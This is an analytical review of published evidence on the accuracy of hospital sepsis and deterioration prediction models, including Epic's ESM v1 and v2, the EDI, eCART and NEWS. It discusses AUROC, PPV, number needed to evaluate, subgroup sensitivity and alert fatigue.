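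The 14.7% figure excludes 1,703 septic patients whose alerts came outside the six-hour window. With all 5,433 septic patients included, the model gave a timely alert in 10% of cases. But the alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's chart, so some of the lateness came from how the hospitals displayed the score. Ostermayer and colleagues think the model also did poorly because their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and had low incomes, differed from those Epic had used to develop it. They did not compare accuracy between groups, so this explanation is untested.

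Two studies cited by Dutta and colleagues found better results for ESM v1. Cull and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.83 when they identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, much as Epic had when it built the model. Currey and Tarabichi obtained 0.77 in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Both figures are within the range Epic claimed. That range therefore seems to have been achievable with a favorable definition of sepsis or in a favorable setting, but it was a poor estimate of the model's accuracy on a typical hospital ward.

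### What the pooled figure covers

Patel and colleagues searched for every independent test of Epic's predictive tools published between January 2018 and August 2025, and found 22 studies. Three of these tested the sepsis model, covering 922,754 hospital stays in total, and their pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70).

Patel and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true accuracy differs from hospital to hospital and estimates the average. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in that average, so a particular hospital can't use it to predict how accurate the score will be there. They also report an I² of 99.7%, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation between the results. With samples this large, I² would be high even if the hospitals differed only modestly, so the spread of AUROCs, from 0.54 to 0.72, is more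 useful to a hospital than the confidence interval or I².

The average also comes from fewer places than the number of stays suggests. Nine of the eleven results come from the network that Lyons and colleagues studied. The other two come from the same Michigan hospital, one from the 2021 study and one from the later study by Kamran and colleagues. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the 2021 study covered December 2018 through October 2019. That falls entirely within the later study's period, so some patients are probably counted twice. The Houston hospitals are missing because Patel and colleagues excluded papers that did not report an AUROC.

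According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the studies largely tested its first-generation models and that researchers had since validated its current sepsis model at four health systems. All three sepsis studies did test the first-generation model, ESM v1. But the pooled figure still described software in use. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 health care organizations were using ESM v1 in May 2025, compared with 78 using ESM v2.

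### The second Epic model at four health systems

Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh worked on both the critical 2021 study and the 2026 test that Epic now cites. In the 2026 test, Wong and colleagues analyzed 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits between August 2023 and March 2025. Each health system had first fine-tuned ESM v2 on its own past patients. ESM v2 then sent the alerts while ESM v1 ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. They set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the septic stays in the analysis.

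| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic referral center | One academic referral center | Six academic and community hospitals | One safety-net hospital |
| Stays and visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| With sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
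| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median lead time before first sepsis-related order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

ESM v1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at these sites and PPVs of 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. ESM v2 did better at every site and every threshold. Judging by the ends of the two ranges, it detected the same share of cases with about half as many false flags. ESM v1's highest AUROC, 0.84, is just above the range Epic had claimed for it. It ranked patients quite well at that site but little better than chance at some of Lyons's hospitals.

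The study's design somewhat favored ESM v2. Epic had trained it on the same Sepsis-3 definition that the study used, but had trained ESM v1 on billing codes. ESM v2 was also the version sending alerts, and an alert can prompt the orders that complete the Sepsis-3 criteria. These advantages are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Dutta and colleagues ran ESM v2 at Mass General Brigham without sending alerts, and their AUROC of 0.89 is in the upper half of the range at the four systems.

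The thresholds vary because each of the four sites had fitted the model to its own patients, so a score of 20 at Michigan did not indicate the same risk as a score of 20 at Emory. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was only 9. At that threshold, the model flagged 82% of septic stays, but also 21% of all visits.

The hospitals also rank differently by AUROC than by PPV. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common among Oregon's patients.

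### What fine-tuning changes about the test

External validations of ESM v1 tested a finished model at a hospital that had played no part in building it. Hospitals train ESM v2 themselves, at least in part. At Mass General Brigham, Epic supplied the model's structure, list of inputs and training settings. The hospital group then trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023 and tested it on visits from 2024. Such a test shows how well a model works on later patients at the hospital where it was trained, but not how well it would work at other hospitals.

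Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for fine-tuning. A hospital with 10,000 visits a year would need three and a half years of records, and the older records would be less useful if practice changed during that time.

The model's accuracy without fine-tuning is less clear. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had fine-tuned the model, and Mass General Brigham had also trained it locally, so neither study shows how much the local data helped.

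Outsiders have reproduced Epic's own figures for ESM v2 more closely than its earlier ones. Epic told Wong and colleagues that ESM v2 had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at its three development sites, and Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 to 0.88 from the company's tests. Those tests also found PPVs of 14% to 20% at 60% sensitivity, and Mass General Brigham found a PPV of 20%.

The scores are still unreliable estimates of risk. Dutta and colleagues rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1 and found that it differed from the observed rate of sepsis by an average of five percentage points, in a population where only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis. Even at very high thresholds, which few patients reached, the PPV never exceeded 50%, so at least half of the patients above those thresholds did not have sepsis.

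### Why the referral centers did worse

ESM v2 had its lowest AUROCs at Michigan and Oregon, both tertiary centers, which take complicated patients referred by other hospitals. Part of the reason is the patients without sepsis. At MetroHealth, half of them left within about five hours. Many had presumably come with minor injuries or illnesses, and almost any model can score a septic patient above someone with a sprained wrist. At Oregon, the median stay without sepsis was a day. A patient recovering from major surgery may have a fever, a fast pulse and a high white cell count without an infection, which makes them much harder to rank below a septic patient.

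The septic patients also differed between hospitals. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department, which usually means the patient caught the infection outside the hospital. At the tertiary centers, more of it began later, in patients already being treated for something else. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such sepsis is more complex and harder to predict.

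The study covers only four health systems, and Emory's six hospitals include academic ones, so it can't show which difference matters most. The results from Mass General Brigham help because they come from a single trained version of the model. There, accuracy seems to depend more on how ill the patients are than on the type of hospital. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. It also fell with urgency at triage, from 0.95 for the "less urgent" group to 0.74 for patients who needed immediate attention. The AUROC was 0.88 at the academic centers and 0.90 at the community hospitals.

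The model ranks patients best in the emergency department, where staff assess every new arrival anyway. It ranks them less well on wards, where hours may pass between a nurse's checks and a warning could add more. The high AUROCs may therefore overstate how much the model's warnings help. Emory had one of the highest AUROCs, but its median lead time before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture was only 1.4 hours, because its patients typically met the sepsis criteria less than four hours after arrival.

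Unlike ESM v1, the new model had nearly the same AUROC when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for a test or treatment. Its lead times varied more. At Oregon, a quarter of the correct flags came with practically no lead, but half came more than three hours before the first order, which is long enough for a doctor to examine the patient and get a lactate result.

### Septic patients without a usable score

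Wong and colleagues had to leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of septic stays at Michigan, 20% at MetroHealth, 15% at Oregon and 10% at Emory.

Counting the excluded cases as ones the model did not flag in advance lowers sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% at Oregon and 54% at Emory. The true figures may be slightly lower, because the researchers also excluded anyone who met the criteria before the software produced its first score.

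Patients who meet the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving are usually with a triage nurse at the time, and may be so obviously ill that no software is needed. Missing an alert for one of them is probably less harmful than missing one for a ward patient overnight. But some of them will have septic shock, for which guidelines recommend antibiotics within an hour, and a hospital can't rely on the model to identify them.

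Wong and colleagues attribute the differences between sites to how quickly staff draw blood, how busy the department is and how soon the laboratory returns a result. Hospitals could reduce the number of patients without a usable score by sending a blood count from triage. A hospital with slow laboratory service needs another way to screen patients in the first hour, even if it buys a better-ranked model.

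### Epic's model for children

Sepsis is much rarer in children than in adults, which makes it harder to predict. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio developed the separate pediatric model that Epic sells for emergency departments. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested it at two emergency departments of Children's Healthcare of Atlanta. The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported when the researchers' standard for a correct alert took account of the threshold in use and when the alert reached staff. They attribute the gap to differences in workflow, documentation and patients, which make published accuracy figures hard to apply to a new hospital.

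A 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* had more worrying results. According to TechTarget, it covered 166,943 emergency visits at eight facilities in New York, of which 189 (about one in 880) involved sepsis. The model identified 36% of the sepsis cases within 24 hours of arrival, with a PPV of 3%. TechTarget also reports a sensitivity of 30% for early detection. This lower figure probably excludes alerts that came after the child already met the sepsis criteria. If so, it is the relevant figure for a warning system.

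The model found about 68 of the 189 children with sepsis, and staff had to assess over 2,000 flagged visits to find them. Its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who were free of sepsis, was 99%. This means very little, although TechTarget presents it as a strength, because sepsis was so rare that a model that never sent an alert would be correct for 99.9% of the children.

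Epic objected that the New York researchers had judged the model by the Phoenix criteria, a recent consensus definition of sepsis in children, while the model uses different criteria. The definition does matter, since sepsis was about three times as frequent in the Atlanta study. But if the Phoenix criteria select the sicker children, those children should be easier to detect, and the objection would not explain why the model missed nearly two thirds of them. Epic also pointed out that septic children in Atlanta received intravenous fluids sooner after the model went live, but this doesn't show how many cases the model missed.

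The New York study also found unequal accuracy. Sensitivity was 22% among Black children, compared with 36% overall, and it was also lower among children under five and at smaller community emergency departments. These differences deserve attention, but they rest on few cases. If, for example, 50 of the 189 septic children were Black, the model would have identified 11 of them, and the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%. The top of that range is almost the same as the overall figure. Other hospitals could check the finding fairly easily by counting missed cases by group in their own records.

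Tests of the adult model have found no such gap. Wong and colleagues saw no large differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that follow from how common sepsis is in each group. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. But a group's AUROC only measures how well the score ranks patients within that group. If septic patients tend to have lower scores in one group than in another, a single threshold will miss more of them in that group, even when the two AUROCs are equal. The pediatric study could detect this kind of problem because it compared sensitivities.

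### Models from other developers

Duke's Sepsis Watch has the best published evidence among the competitors described here, because its developers tested it at another health system. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied it to 205,005 visits at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. The evaluators included members of Duke's own team, so an independent test would carry more weight.

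These AUROCs are higher than most of ESM v2's, but much of the difference may come from the setting. Sepsis Watch was tested only on emergency patients. ESM v2 reached 0.92 at MetroHealth, where most visits were short and most sepsis began in the emergency department.

Sepsis Watch and ESM v2 differ even less in the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes the PPV across all levels of sensitivity. Sepsis Watch scored 0.18 to 0.25 at Summa, and ESM v2 scored 0.24 at Mass General Brigham under Sepsis-3 and 0.16 under Medicare's definition. The AUPRC rises with the frequency of sepsis, so we can't tell from these figures which model is better. But they suggest that staff using Sepsis Watch would also see many false alerts, despite its AUROC near 0.95.

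Dutta and colleagues describe a similar contrast for SepsisFinder, a model from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. It had an AUROC of 0.95 but an AUPRC of 0.19, even though 9.7% of the patients had sepsis. They also cite DeepAISE, from Emory University, which reached an AUROC of 0.90 in intensive care, where ESM v2 performs worst. Both studies tested the models on past records, not in live use.

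The accuracy of TREWS and COMPOSER is harder to assess. Wong and colleagues write that the AUROCs reported for these two models and for Sepsis Watch have generally been higher than those for ESM v2. The papers they cite for TREWS and COMPOSER come from the teams that built the models, and mainly concern how clinicians adopted the system or what happened to patients afterwards. The history of ESM v1 is a reason to treat developers' accuracy figures with caution, whether the developer is a company or a university. A developer's figure could be too high for a community hospital, but it could in principle also be too low, because universities develop these models on the kind of complicated patients for whom prediction is hardest.

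Wong and colleagues also say that ESM v2 outperforms simpler, more widely used tools such as SIRS and qSOFA, but they base this on other researchers' results and did not run those tools on their own 227,091 stays. As the Michigan figures for ESM v1 showed, the label and the cut-off time alone can change an AUROC by more than the differences between these models. A hospital choosing between two models would learn more from running both silently on the same patients for a few months than from comparing their published AUROCs.

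## How accurate are the deterioration scores?

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six deterioration scores on the same patients at seven Yale New Haven Health System hospitals. eCART was clearly the best at ranking patients by risk. The EDI did slightly worse than NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand. However, two of the researchers have a financial interest in eCART, and the results of any such comparison depend on what counts as deterioration.

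### Transfers and deaths as outcomes

Edelson and colleagues counted a patient as deteriorating if, within 24 hours of a score, the patient died on a ward or moved directly from a ward to intensive care. This happened in 16,693 of 362,926 stays (4.6%). Nearly four in five of those stays involved a transfer to intensive care, which staff decide on.

A transfer to intensive care may mean that ward staff overlooked a decline until it was severe, or that they noticed it early and wanted closer monitoring. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, tested the EDI at eight Midwestern hospitals and read the records of 50 patients who met the study's definition of deterioration. They found no preventable cases. For most of these patients, staff either already knew they were critically ill or had appropriately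 moved them to intensive care. The sample is small, but it suggests that a score can correctly predict many transfers without giving staff new information.

Deaths are easier to identify, but many are expected. About 3,500 of the Yale patients died on a ward without first going to intensive care. Edelson and colleagues did not exclude patients receiving palliative care, so some of these patients had probably chosen comfort over further treatment. A high score for such a patient counts as a correct prediction, even though a rapid response team has nothing to do. Byrd and colleagues excluded events that followed a comfort-care order.

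The mix of outcomes also affects the AUROC. At the Midwestern hospitals, the EDI's AUROC for death was 0.87 within both 12 and 72 hours. For transfer to intensive care, it was 0.76 within 12 hours and 0.68 within 72. The same score will therefore tend to have a higher AUROC in a study where deaths make up more of the events.

### What is known about the EDI's inputs

Epic trained the EDI to predict two outcomes, according to Byrd and colleagues: escalation of care within 12 hours (a transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response or cardiac arrest team) and death within 38 hours. The model is an ordinal logistic regression, which treats the outcomes as steps of increasing severity. In its usual form, the calculation is:

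P(outcome k or worse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aₖ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here k is either escalation or death. Each outcome has its own constant aₖ, but the weights b are the same for both. If Epic used this form, the model ranks patients in the same order for both outcomes. This shared ranking suits a patient with an unnoticed hemorrhage better than a frail patient who is expected to die soon and whom nobody plans to transfer.

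*Prediction of 48-h Intensive Care Unit Mortality in Hospitalized Cancer Patients* (Leung, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists age, systolic blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, heart rate, white cell and platelet counts, sodium and potassium among the inputs that commonly contribute to the score. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a 2021 study from Michigan, notes that Epic had not made the model's parameters or training procedure public. As of 2024, no journal had published a study of how Epic developed the model, according to Edelson and colleagues.

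### Six scores on the same patients

The Yale comparison included eCART, the EDI, NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS and the Rothman Index, a commercial score from PeraHealth. Because the EDI updated most often, the researchers matched each EDI score with the latest available values of the other scores. They then picked one random moment from each stay, so that long stays wouldn't dominate the result, and repeated this 100 times.

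To compare PPVs fairly, they matched the other scores to NEWS at its two existing thresholds. A NEWS of 5 had a sensitivity of about 50%, so they chose the threshold on each other score with the closest sensitivity. For a NEWS of 7, they matched specificity instead, at about 98.5%.

| Score | AUROC | PPV, matched to NEWS 5 | PPV, matched to NEWS 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% |
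| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| EDI | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% |

MEWS has the lowest AUROC but a higher PPV than the EDI in both columns. The comparison at the lower threshold favors MEWS, because its coarse point scale allowed a sensitivity of only 44% there. At the higher threshold, however, the sensitivities are closely matched, and MEWS caught slightly more cases than the EDI. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many no hospital would use, so it can favor a score that does worse at the practical ones.

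Using machine learning evidently does not guarantee that a score will outperform NEWS. Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead to its gradient-boosted trees and additional inputs, especially trends. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the previous 24 hours, which none of the other five scores use. Using trends probably also reduces false alerts for patients whose readings are abnormal but stable, such as those with long-standing atrial fibrillation.

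### Does the gain matter on the ward?

A hospital that calls a team once per patient needs to know how many patients each score would flag during a stay and how many deteriorations it would catch. The Yale results below are converted to 1,000 stays, 46 of which involved deterioration.

| Threshold | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS 5 | 318 | 39 |
| eCART 94 | 203 | 39 |
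| EDI 41 | 335 | 38 |
| NEWS 7 | 142 | 31 |
| eCART 97 | 129 | 35 |
| EDI 54 | 105 | 25 |

At the lower threshold, eCART catches no more patients than NEWS but flags 115 fewer, a reduction of more than a third. At the higher threshold, it flags 13 fewer and catches four more. A hospital with 15,000 such stays a year using eCART at the higher threshold would flag about 200 fewer patients and catch 60 more deteriorations. That gain is worthwhile if staff hadn't already noticed those 60 patients, but Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often staff had.

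The EDI comes much closer to NEWS here than in the table of PPVs. At the lower threshold, it flags 17 more stays per 1,000 than NEWS and catches one fewer case. It also spends more time above the threshold (8.9% of the sampled moments, compared with 6.0% for NEWS), which is a bigger problem if staff get repeated alerts than if they review each patient once.

Edelson and colleagues also report that the median lead time at the higher threshold was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS and 1 for the EDI. They counted the lead time as zero whenever a score missed a deterioration. The EDI missed 46% of deteriorations, so its median falls among the shortest lead times for those it caught. The one-hour median therefore mostly reflects the EDI's low sensitivity at that threshold and does not show that its correct alerts came late.

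### How far to trust the ranking

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* discloses that Edelson owns equity in AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and that Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on the score and receive royalties. These interests are relevant to both eCART's good result and the EDI's poor one, because the two products compete.

The researchers also calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored records, while the EDI and the Rothman Index ran live and staff could see them. As with live sepsis alerts, a visible score can change the outcome it predicts. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents a transfer, the alert counts as false. The results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts to rapid response nurses, which makes a large distortion less likely.

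A newer study, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025), reports AUROCs of 0.834 for eCART and 0.766 for NEWS across 133 million stored scores. Both values are lower than in the Yale study, probably because this analysis used every score instead of one per stay, but the gap between eCART and NEWS is about 0.07 in both studies. The newer study also comes from eCART's developers, so neither comparison is independent evidence of eCART's advantage.

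It is less certain whether NEWS or the EDI is more accurate. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that the EDI appeared to do better than NEWS in studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration, and staff who could see the EDI may have called the team because of it. Those calls would make the EDI look more accurate at Vanderbilt, but they do not explain the Michigan result.

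Few early warning scores are more accurate than NEWS2. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, a 2025 review, cites an evaluation in which it matched or outperformed 36 other scores in 120 of 123 patient groups. The review also cites an argument that predicting death within 24 hours more accurately would add little clinical value, and that developers should work on ease of use instead. This is reasonable for death, which these scores already predict well, but the Yale figures suggest that a better model could save staff a good deal of work by reducing false alerts.

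### The EDI at other hospitals

Byrd and colleagues ran the EDI without showing clinicians its scores. They defined deterioration as mechanical ventilation, transfer to intensive care or death, and it occurred in 10.3% of 13,918 stays. The AUROC was 0.76 for individual scores predicting deterioration within 12 hours and 0.69 for whole stays. The sepsis model at Tufts, by contrast, looked better per stay. One likely reason for the difference is that Byrd's study included only admitted patients, whereas the Tufts study included many short emergency visits.

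These hospitals would have needed an EDI threshold of 37 to catch half of the moments followed by deterioration. At that threshold, the positive predictive value was 2.1%. The EDI also consistently overestimated risk.

The score's sensitivity for patients under 60 was only 56% of its sensitivity for older patients, although its flags in the younger group were more often correct. Age is one of the inputs, so a younger patient may need worse vital signs to reach the same score. Sensitivity was also about a third lower for American Indian and Alaska Native patients than for White patients, but only 33 patients in the former group deteriorated. Byrd and colleagues suggest that differences in who gets transferred, and when, could explain the gap. But if staff had waited until these patients were sicker, their scores should have been higher, and more of them should have been flagged.

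In the meta-analysis that also covered the first sepsis model, Patel and colleagues calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for the EDI from 15 sets of results, which ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Seven of these sets, covering two thirds of all the stays, come from the Yale hospitals. The meta-analysis does not include the study by Byrd and colleagues. The pooled value is close to the 0.80 that Epic reported when it judged the model once per stay. But in late 2022 Epic began judging every score, which it said "more accurately represents the experience clinicians have", and its average fell to 0.71.

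Some clinicians at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had used a high EDI as a reason to discuss palliative care, so Leung and colleagues tested whether the score could identify patients who would die within 48 hours of a transfer to intensive care. Patients died within that time after 236 of the 1,987 transfers. The AUROC was 0.66 for the last score before the transfer order and 0.56 for the score a day earlier. At the best threshold, 82% of the flagged patients survived the 48 hours, so the score is a poor basis for advising against intensive care. These results don't show that the EDI fails to detect deterioration in cancer patients, because everyone in the study had already deteriorated. The average score rose from about 41 a day before the transfer order to 54 just before it, but without scores from patients who stayed on the ward, we can't tell how well the EDI separates them from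 patients who were transferred.

### Nurses' concern as an input

Nurses often recognize deterioration by intuition rather than from routine vital signs, according to *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a review by Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015). CONCERN, the score based on nurses' charting patterns, is designed to use that intuition without asking nurses to report it. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* explains that these patterns can change before vital signs do, but that doctors may not have time to read the entries.

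The potential benefit of these scores is earlier warning. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), a preprint by the system's developers, claims that CONCERN identifies risk up to 42 hours earlier than other systems. That figure is the longest lead time, not the typical one. Lead time also means little without the rate of false alerts, because a score could achieve the longest lead by flagging every patient on admission.

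Sarah Rossetti, first author of the published trial, said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions. It is designed to rely on nurses' suspicion, so it helps little when the nurse has noticed nothing.

This dependence creates risks that a score based on blood pressure doesn't have. On an understaffed night, a patient's score could stay low because a worried nurse has no time for extra checks. A new rule requiring more frequent vital signs could raise scores across a ward with no change in the patients. Nurses might also check a patient less often because the mark is green, which would then help keep it green. These problems follow from the design, and a hospital would have to monitor its own wards to learn how often they occur.

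*Data vs. Intuition*, by Edelson, Carey and colleagues, tested nurses' judgment more directly, using the records of 14,265 ward patients from 2019 to 2021. When a patient counted as high risk, the nurse chose one of two labels, "stable/expected" or "managing instability". Of the patients with the "managing instability" label, 12.1% later deteriorated, compared with 7.0% of the others, so the label carried some information. But adding it to the scores lowered the AUROC of eCART from 0.78 to 0.75 and that of MEWS from 0.72 to 0.71. The label alone had an AUROC of 0.56.

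The yes-or-no label was too crude to settle whether nurses' judgment adds anything. It cannot distinguish mild unease from alarm, and when a patient who deteriorated and one who did not have the same label, the AUROC counts the pair as half correct. Nurses also recorded it only for patients already considered high risk, which excluded patients whose numbers were reassuring but whose nurses were worried. Intuition might add most for those patients. The drop in eCART's AUROC may reflect how the researchers combined the two measures more than the quality of the nurses' judgment, because a well-fitted model can give an unhelpful input almost no weight. The researchers recommend testing graded measures of intuition next.

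## How many alerts are false, and do clinicians stop responding?

Most sepsis alerts are false, even when the model is accurate, because few patients develop sepsis. Clinicians may also respond less as false alerts accumulate, though this is much less certain. Many researchers say they do, but few have measured it.

### Why a good model still gives mostly false alerts

A sepsis model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would be very good. The table shows how this hypothetical model would perform in groups of 10,000 patients that differ only in how common sepsis is.

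| Patients with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | PPV | NNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 3% | 240 | 485 | 33% | 3 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 63 |

The number of false alerts hardly changes, while the number of true alerts falls from 1,600 to 8.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds of sepsis after an alert = odds before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

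For this model, the multiplier is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. When 1% of patients have sepsis, the odds are 1 to 99 before an alert and 16 to 99 after it, which gives the PPV of 14%. For half of the alerts to be true, the multiplier would have to be 99, which requires a specificity of 99.2% at the same sensitivity.

*Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* tested a model on 17,441 past hospital stays, 557 of which (3.2%) involved sepsis. The model flagged 388 of those 557 stays and 3,144 others, so 11% of its flags were correct. The other flags were false only in the sense that the patient never met the study's definition of sepsis. In 29% of all flagged stays, the patient had a sepsis-related test, treatment or outcome within 48 hours of the first alert, most often a culture. Some of the false alerts therefore concerned patients who needed attention anyway.

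### Which NNE fits which task?

For ESM v2, Wong and colleagues calculated the NNE over three time horizons at their four health systems.

| Sepsis occurs | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| At any later time in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The four-hour range, 24 to 69, applies if doctors are expected to stop other work and examine the patient after each alert. The 12-hour range, 21 to 35, covers about one nursing shift, so it suits a decision to check vital signs more often until the next shift. The whole-stay range, 4 to 8, suits a one-time decision such as adding a patient to a sepsis watchlist. A hospital that pages a doctor at every alert shouldn't plan its staffing around an NNE of 4 to 8.

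The four-hour figures are high because sepsis is very rare in such a short period. At Michigan, specificity was higher for individual scores (96%) than for whole stays (83%), but the published figures imply that only about one score in 400 came in the four hours before sepsis.

These NNEs also count scores, not patients. With a new score every 15 minutes, a patient who stays above the threshold for two hours adds eight to the count, so an NNE of 69 doesn't mean staff must examine 69 different people. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a four-hour NNE of 109 for ESM v1 at Michigan, although the Michigan study used a different threshold and definition of sepsis.

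### How many alerts do hospitals get?

The largest count comes from Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Using ESM v1 scores from four health systems, they counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case, there were 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients, or about 40 per hospital. Three weeks after the first case, there were 35% fewer patients (6,634) but 43% more alerts (1,363 a day). The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

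Part of that increase in the share occurred because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The cancellations alone wouldn't have raised the total. The study didn't check how many alerts were correct. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, not for a virus.

Alert volume also depends on the model and the rule for sending alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 TREWS alerts over two years at five hospitals, or about nine per hospital per day. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* reports that Epic's sepsis model generated more than 140,000 alerts at Yale in the first ten months of 2023, or about 460 a day across the health system. These totals aren't directly comparable, because the hospitals differ in size and the Yale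 count probably includes repeated alerts on the same patients.

*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, in Healthcare IT News, reports the company's own finding that its model alerted for 27% fewer patients than scoring methods like SIRS. SIRS flags so many patients that a model could flag 27% fewer and still flag a great many.

### Have researchers measured alert fatigue?

Alert fatigue means that staff respond to alerts less often, or more slowly, than they would if they had received fewer alerts or more accurate ones. To show that it is happening, researchers have to record how staff respond, because the number of alerts measures only workload.

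Most papers on sepsis scores infer fatigue from the PPV or the number of alerts without measuring how clinicians respond. The 2021 Michigan study concluded that ESM v1 created "a large burden of alert fatigue" because it flagged 18% of hospitalized patients. Tuttle and colleagues write that 24 false alerts for each true one may contribute to fatigue, but the model at Tufts ran silently, so no clinician had seen an alert. In its introduction, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* treats fatigue as a common result of false alerts, as part of its case for a more selective model.

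The most direct test of alert fatigue comes from primary care. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analyzed almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, received by 112 clinicians in and around New York City. They compared two explanations for the fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitization, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

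The results fit overload better than desensitization. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower rate of acceptance. If a clinician who gets two reminders per visit accepts 25% of them, a similar clinician who gets four would accept about 12%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Desensitization would predict that acceptance of a new reminder declines over time, but it did not decline for six newly introduced reminders.

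This is good evidence that clinicians' response rates are related to the number of reminders they receive, but it compares different clinicians. Those with more reminders may also have received less useful ones, in which case ignoring them was reasonable. Earlier work cited by Ancker and colleagues conflicts. One review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, but in another study, responses to a clinical-trial recruitment alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A doctor can postpone a vaccination reminder without much risk, so the effect may be quite different in size for sepsis alerts.

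At Yale, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) attributes this to alert fatigue and workflow burden as much as to a failure of the model. At hospitals that adopted eCART, nurses completed the sepsis screen or an assessment of their own worry for over 90% of patients with high scores.

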